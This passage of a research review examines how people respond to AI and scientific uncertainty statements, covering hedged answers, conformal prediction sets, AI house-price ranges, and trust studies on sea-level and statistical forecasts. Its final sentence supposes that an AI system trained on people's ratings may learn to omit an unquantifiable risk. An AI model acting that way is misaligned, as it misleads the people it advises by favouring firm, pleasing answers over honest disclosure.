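Rathi and colleagues estimated the risk of relying on a wrong emphatic answer by multiplying how often people relied on emphatic answers by how often those answers were wrong. The risk for GPT-4o was 7.5% in English (66% × 11%) and 11.7% in Japanese (79% × 15%). For Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, it was 25% and 55%. These estimates are rough because the error rates came from exam questions and the reliance rates from trivia. Relying on GPT-4o's emphatic answers was also not obviously a mistake, since 85% to 89% of them were right and looking up an answer takes time.

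### Several possible answers instead of one

An adviser can also express uncertainty by listing several possible answers. Conformal methods can produce such lists as well as intervals, and the lists get longer when the model is less sure. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) tested these lists in a pre-registered experiment against another kind of list that contained the right answer equally often, which isolated the benefit of the uncertainty information. People did better with the conformal lists.

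Other experiments compare lists with a single answer. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) cites one by Babbar and colleagues in which lists raised people's accuracy. It also cites work by Straitouri and colleagues on the harm lists do when people would have been right without them. However, standard conformal lists may not be the best lists for people. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) cites a different way of building lists that led to higher human accuracy.

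These results fit poorly with Hullman and colleagues' doubts about whether people can use prediction sets, but the tasks help explain why. Someone sorting photographs can look at the picture and rule out two of the three animals listed. A person reading an interval for next year's inflation usually has no such evidence and has to treat the whole interval as possible.

### When a warning improves a decision

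| Experiment | Did the warning separate right answers from wrong ones? | What else could people use? | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues, matched wording | Yes, fairly well | Their own limited knowledge | None |
| Kim and colleagues | No, it was random | Links and web searches | Higher with first-person hedges |
| Fregosi and colleagues | On 8 of 15 puzzles | Their own first answer | Much higher where it did, almost unchanged where it didn't |
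| Villavicencio and colleagues | Not established | Links and web searches | No clear change |

A statement of uncertainty helps someone choose between answers only if it changes which one they pick. If a model is 45% sure of its answer and a reader would be right 35% of the time without help, the reader should still take the model's answer, even if the hedge is honest. If the reader could be right 75% of the time after a short search, the same hedge is a good reason to search. This explains why better wording changed beliefs but not answers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, while even random hedges helped in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

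If a cue is no more common on wrong answers than on right ones, and the advice is better than the alternatives, the cue merely lowers trust. A cue can also lead people to skip checking when it looks like the result of an investigation, as the argument diagram apparently did. Developers should therefore measure people's accuracy separately for right and wrong advice, and record whether people checked the advice. A fall in overall agreement could mean either that people have become better at recognizing wrong advice or that they trust all advice less.

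### Questions that already have answers

Nearly all these tasks had a correct answer at the time. The medical facts were in a reference source, the puzzles had solutions, and the number of beans in the jar was fixed. The experiments therefore tested how people respond to uncertainty that more information could have resolved, not to irreducible uncertainty. A house valuation experiment by Prabhudesai and colleagues, which Kim and colleagues cite, comes closer to forecasting because it showed people a range of possible values. Seeing the range made them slow down and think more analytically.

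Some findings should still apply to forecasts because they concern how people read text. The length effect doesn't depend on the answer being known, so a long explanation of next year's harvest will probably seem more reliable than a short one. The findings about the confidence people read into plain statements and about differences between languages probably apply to forecasts too. Detailed diagrams might discourage people from looking up a forecaster's record, though nobody in these experiments had that option.

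The benefits of checking a medical answer may not carry over to forecasts. A web search can correct a wrong answer, but it can't show whether a drought will happen. Someone who reads "I'm not sure" as an instruction to look further might put off a decision without learning anything. They would do better to compare the forecast with another one, or to choose an action that works tolerably well whether or not the drought happens.

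The gain in Fregosi and colleagues' experiment is also impossible when the uncertainty is irreducible. If every event in a group has a 70% chance of happening, no forecaster can reserve high confidence for the ones that will happen. The best possible discrimination score is then 0.5, no better than guessing, even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster.

These experiments may understate the value of communicating uncertainty because they mostly rewarded people for picking the most likely answer, while many decisions depend on the probability itself. For example, the fishery manager's promise to buyers was worth making at a 14% chance of a low stock but not at 20%, though a low stock was unlikely either way. Matched wording could change a decision like that even if it changed nobody's answer to an exam question.

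Forecasts also need a different definition of overreliance. Kim and colleagues define it as agreeing with a wrong answer. By that definition, a farmer who plants because of a forecast 80% chance of rain has overrelied on the forecast if the rain doesn't come, even if the forecast was good. A fairer test would be whether an 80% chance of rain justified planting, given the costs and benefits.

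## How people respond when told that uncertainty cannot be removed

Researchers have rarely told people that the uncertainty in some advice can't be reduced and then measured their response. Of the two most direct attempts, one used an AI system's house price estimates and the other used scientists' predictions of sea-level rise. Studies of official statistics help interpret the results because they compare different ways of admitting uncertainty.

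### House prices with a labelled margin

In *Balancing the Unknown*, Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025) asked 80 people in the United States to estimate the prices of 12 houses from four facts about each, such as its living space. After each guess, participants saw a simulated AI system's price range and could revise their estimate. The margin on either side of the system's estimate varied from 3% to 90%. The researchers told half the participants that this margin was "data uncertainty", their plain term for aleatoric uncertainty, and the other half that it was "knowledge uncertainty", their term for epistemic uncertainty. A tutorial explained the source of the uncertainty and how it could be reduced, and the researchers excluded anyone who twice failed a test on it.

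The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (AI estimate − first estimate)

The AI estimate here is the midpoint of the range. Someone who first guesses $400,000, sees a range centred on $500,000 and moves to $450,000 gives that estimate a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt the midpoint. The analysis left out answers with a weight below 0 or above 1.2.

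People gave the advice a weight of about 0.88 when the range was very narrow and didn't contain their first guess. For the widest ranges, the fitted model implies a weight of about 0.57 with the "data" label and 0.42 with the "knowledge" label. The difference in slopes was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). With only 40 people per label, the results are compatible both with no difference and with reliance falling twice as fast under the "knowledge" label. The paper's conclusion presents the steeper fall as a finding, which is more than the test supports.

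People's first guesses mattered much more than the label. If the AI system's range contained the first guess, the weight was only about 0.3, however wide the range was. This doesn't necessarily mean that people ignored the advice. Someone who guesses $450,000 and then sees a range of $400,000 to $600,000 may reasonably keep the guess, which the formula scores as a weight of 0. Holstein and colleagues warn that a wider range is more likely to contain the first guess. People may therefore feel that the system has confirmed their guess when its estimate is very uncertain.

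### Both kinds at once

In a second experiment, Holstein and colleagues had another 80 people value 16 properties. One group saw only a price range, while the other also saw separate ratings of data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty, each from "very low" to "very high". The average weight of advice was 0.48 for the range alone and 0.45 with the ratings, not a significant difference.

Among people who saw the ratings, reliance fell as either kind of uncertainty rose. The table shows the change in weight compared with a rating of "very low", for people whose first guess was outside the range.

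| Rating | Data uncertainty | Knowledge uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.13 | −0.03 |
| High | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| Very high | −0.27 | −0.24 |

Data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty didn't differ significantly at any level. When both were very low, the average weight given to the advice was 0.88. When both were very high, it was 0.18, and at least half of the answers ignored the advice completely. In an exploratory analysis, when uncertainty was high, people who saw the ratings rejected advice more often than people who saw only the range. The evidence was clearer for data uncertainty (p = 0.026) than for knowledge uncertainty (p = 0.053).

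These results don't show that people used the ratings. Higher ratings of either kind came with wider price ranges, and each kind contributed about half of the width on average. People who looked only at the range would therefore have produced much the same results. The researchers could have tested this by fitting the same model to the group that never saw the ratings, but they fitted it only to the group that did.

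Treating the two kinds of uncertainty alike was also reasonable in the first experiment, because the simulated errors grew with the width of the range in the same way under both labels. In the second experiment, the researchers made the system's errors larger when knowledge uncertainty was higher, so discounting that kind more heavily would probably have improved people's estimates.

The task gave participants no option to wait or gather more information, so the experiments provide little evidence on whether the label "irreducible" stops people from searching for information that doesn't exist. The term "data uncertainty" might encourage such a search, since it sounds like a shortage of data. The tutorial dealt with this problem, but most users of an AI adviser won't have had a tutorial.

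Holstein and colleagues suggest showing only epistemic uncertainty when an unfamiliar case, such as a rare disease, is dangerous, so that a doctor knows to consult someone else. For house prices, they would show both kinds, perhaps with an overall figure first and the details on request. Showing only epistemic uncertainty seems risky, because a doctor who sees a low value might think the patient's outcome is nearly certain. The argument for it also depends partly on a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

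### Hoping for a perfect forecast

People may rely less on good advice simply because the outcome is hard to predict. In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, Berkeley Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti report nine studies with 4,820 participants, in which people were less likely to use even the best possible algorithm when the task was less predictable. They attribute this to "diminishing sensitivity", meaning that each extra unit of error bothers people less than the one before.

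Suppose the annoyance an error causes equals the square root of the error's size. An algorithm that is always off by 4 units causes an annoyance of 2. A human forecaster who is exactly right half the time and off by 9 the other half has a larger average error, 4.5, but causes an average annoyance of only 1.5. Someone who feels this way will choose the less accurate forecaster for the chance of a perfect answer.

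According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, participants became more likely to choose their own predictions as uncertainty rose, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average. Admitting that a perfect forecast is impossible may therefore lead people to trust their own guesses, which face the same limit, even if they are told that the system has a smaller average error. However, these studies varied how unpredictable the task was and did not test the effect of describing the uncertainty as irreducible.

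### Confidence shown beside a range

People respond to a separate statement about how good a forecast is. In *Mixed Uncertainty in One View*, Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen (2026) ran three experiments in which a total of 923 people played electricity grid operators. Participants saw a wind forecast with a shaded range and decided whether to cut the power to prevent a wildfire. Some forecasts also came with a statement that the forecasters' confidence was low or high.

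The bonus payments made it worth cutting the power if the chance of dangerous wind was above 35%. The researchers set the outcomes to match the probabilities in the charts, so responding to the confidence statement apparently brought no financial benefit. The statement still changed people's decisions, and several designs using icons or colours had effects similar to those of text.

The results of this study suggest that people can use a range together with a judgement about its quality. They may find "low confidence" easier to act on than a statement about which kind of uncertainty they face. However, the forecasts in the study did not come from an AI system, and low confidence is not the same as irreducible uncertainty.

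### Four feet, or between one and seven

*Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (Howe, MacInnis and colleagues, 2019) tested trust rather than reliance, using a nationally representative sample of 1,174 American adults. Some read only that scientists expected the oceans to rise about 4 feet in a century. Others also read that the rise could be as much as 7 feet, and a third group also read that it could be as little as 1 foot or as much as 7. Half of the respondents then read a passage about storm surges.

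Giving both a best and a worst case raised the share of people with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points compared with the single estimate, and made people more willing to accept the message, according to Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm*. Giving only the worst case had neither effect. When the storm passage was added to the full range, the share with high trust was 4.9 points lower than with the single estimate alone. The pattern held across education levels and political parties.

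The storm passage turned a gain of 7.9 points into a loss of 4.9, a swing of 12.8 points. If the six versions had equal numbers of readers, each had about 196, and the difference between two such groups has a margin of error of roughly 8 to 10 points. Chance could easily explain the 4.9-point loss, but not the 12.8-point swing. The passage therefore probably removed the benefit of giving a range, but the results don't establish that it made scientists less trusted than if they had given one number.

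### What the storm passage told people

The passage that Howe and colleagues call an acknowledgement of irreducible uncertainty also predicted specific harms. Giesbrecht's *Striking the Right Degree of Uncertainty for Communicating Global Warming Impacts* quotes part of it, which said that storms would become more intense, the sea would surge as high as 20 feet and cities would suddenly flood. The passage also told respondents that the full damage couldn't be measured. The quoted parts don't say that more research wouldn't narrow the estimate.

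The passage that reduced trust had no effect on it when added to the single estimate, or to the estimate with only a worst case. This suggests that neither frightening details nor an admission of unpredictability is enough to reduce trust by itself. The extra danger might still have contributed, because people can suspect that someone describing a disaster is trying to manipulate them. Giesbrecht reports that the researchers thought the passage might have drawn attention to the worst case.

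A better explanation for the pattern is that the range no longer seemed to limit what might happen. People had just read that sea level would rise between 1 and 7 feet, and then learned about 20-foot surges and damage that nobody could measure. After that, the range was no longer a sign that the scientists knew what they were talking about. The passage didn't contradict the range, since a temporary surge is different from a permanent rise in sea level, but many readers may not have separated the two.

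This explanation is still a guess, because every version of the passage combined danger, unpredictability and the lack of a limit. A clearer test would keep the range of 1 to 7 feet and add only that no foreseeable research could narrow it.

### Ranges and vague warnings

Experiments on official statistics also suggest that people trust a number less when they are told it is uncertain but given no bound. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, participants read about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw a single number, another also saw a range, and a third saw the number with a statement that there was some uncertainty and it "could be somewhat higher or lower".

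| | Number alone | Number with range | Number with statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the source | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range had no significant effect on trust in the number or in its source, while the statement reduced both. Across the four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and had almost no effect on trust in the source. The statement lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21. Prior attitudes to immigration didn't change how people responded to uncertainty about migration figures.

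Some loss of trust in an uncertain number is appropriate, but the vague wording "somewhat higher or lower" probably made readers assume too much uncertainty. The unemployment range was only about 5% either side of the estimate, yet people who read the vague wording considered the number much less certain than people who saw the range did. When only the word "estimated" was added, readers didn't notice any uncertainty.

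In a field test, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website saw an article that gave unemployment as 3.9%, either alone or with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Readers who saw the range considered the figure slightly less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians about as much as other readers did.

In one experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the unemployment range and found no significant effect on perceived uncertainty. A range can therefore preserve trust even if readers don't understand how much uncertainty it represents. An adviser would need to explain whether the range is wide or narrow for the decision at hand.

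### From present facts to future deaths

These statistics described the present or the past, so their uncertainty could in principle be reduced. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) first repeated the comparison between a numerical range and a vague statement of uncertainty with 10,519 people in 12 countries, using an estimate of how many older Covid-19 patients needed hospital care. On a seven-point scale, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points and the vague statement lowered it by 0.26. Only the vague statement clearly lowered trust in the source, by 0.12 points.

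The researchers then gave 2,309 people in the UK an estimate of average daily Covid-19 deaths for either the past week or the coming one. Trust in the number averaged 4.12 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.23 with a range and 3.76 with a vague statement. The effects didn't differ significantly between past and future estimates, and neither format significantly changed trust in the source.

This study is the best evidence here that people tolerate a range around a future event about as well as one around a present fact. But no one told the participants that the uncertainty about the coming week was irreducible. The forecast range was also much wider than the range for the present figure (371 to 1,081 deaths a day, compared with 439 to 698), because the researchers didn't want to publish false figures during a pandemic.

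Kerr and colleagues, however, cite a study in which giving future Covid-19 deaths as a range lowered general trust in scientists. Admitting uncertainty increased trust in the sea-level study, but it never did so in their own experiments or those of van der Bles and colleagues. This may be because a single figure for sea level in a hundred years sounds implausibly precise, while people expect the government to know how many workers are unemployed.

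### Whether to disclose it anyway

People tend to prefer a 30% chance of a gain to a chance somewhere between 20% and 40%. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses food risks for the EU, acknowledges this in its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* but still holds that openness requires disclosing uncertainty. Its companion paper, *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, adds that decision-makers need to know about the uncertainty to decide rationally.

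Leaving out the uncertainty also doesn't make a forecast seem certain. *Communicating uncertainty in seasonal and interannual climate forecasts in Europe* notes that people often infer uncertainty from a weather forecast that gives a single value. Fygenson and colleagues warn that these assumptions vary widely and may not match the evidence. Omitting the range also risks a larger loss of trust later, because a forecast of exactly 4 feet looks wrong if the sea rises 6 feet, while a forecast of 1 to 7 feet doesn't. The experiments here mostly measured trust right after people read the message, so they can't show how large that later loss would be.

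However, disclosure alone may not change decisions. *Lost in Projection* found that 54% of climate risk and vulnerability assessments described sea-level rise as deeply uncertain, but only 8.3% of decisions took this into account. Another 71% relied on a single projection. The paper attributes this partly to poor communication, including terminology that leads planners to treat scenarios as predictions.

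A second position is to disclose uncertainty with bounds and a next step. The evidence for bounds is fairly good, and van der Bles and colleagues and Kerr and colleagues all recommend numerical ranges. Howe goes further, suggesting in the Stanford News article that scientists could highlight uncertainty with predictable bounds without overwhelming the public with factors that can't be quantified. Leaving out those factors could protect trust by hiding what matters most. A coastal town that plans for a sea-level rise of 1 to 7 feet and hears nothing about storm surges may build its sea wall too low. The scientists could instead give a separate range for surges, if they can defend one, and say which kinds of damage neither range covers.

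None of these trust experiments tested the effect of including a next step, such as a date for reviewing the forecast or an action that would work across the whole range. The argument for including one is that it gives people something to do about uncertainty they can't remove. The paper on European climate forecasts offers a little indirect support. It cites research in which people supported action on climate change more when the uncertainty was about when an impact would occur than when it was about how likely the impact was. Uncertainty about timing may be easier to plan around, but that research measured support for a policy, not how well people planned.

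A third position is to tailor the message to the decision. Someone choosing a beach for next summer doesn't need to know about storm surges in 2100, but an engineer designing a sea wall does. Holstein and colleagues' idea of giving details on request is one version of this. According to the food authority's guidance, young and highly educated people want more detail about uncertainty than less educated groups do. No experiment described here compared tailored messages with a standard one, so the case for tailoring rests mostly on these differences in what people need and want.

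Tailoring becomes misleading if the adviser chooses what to say based on how people react. People's ratings tend to favour firm answers, so an AI system trained on them may learn to leave out an unquantifiable risk, even when advising the engineer.
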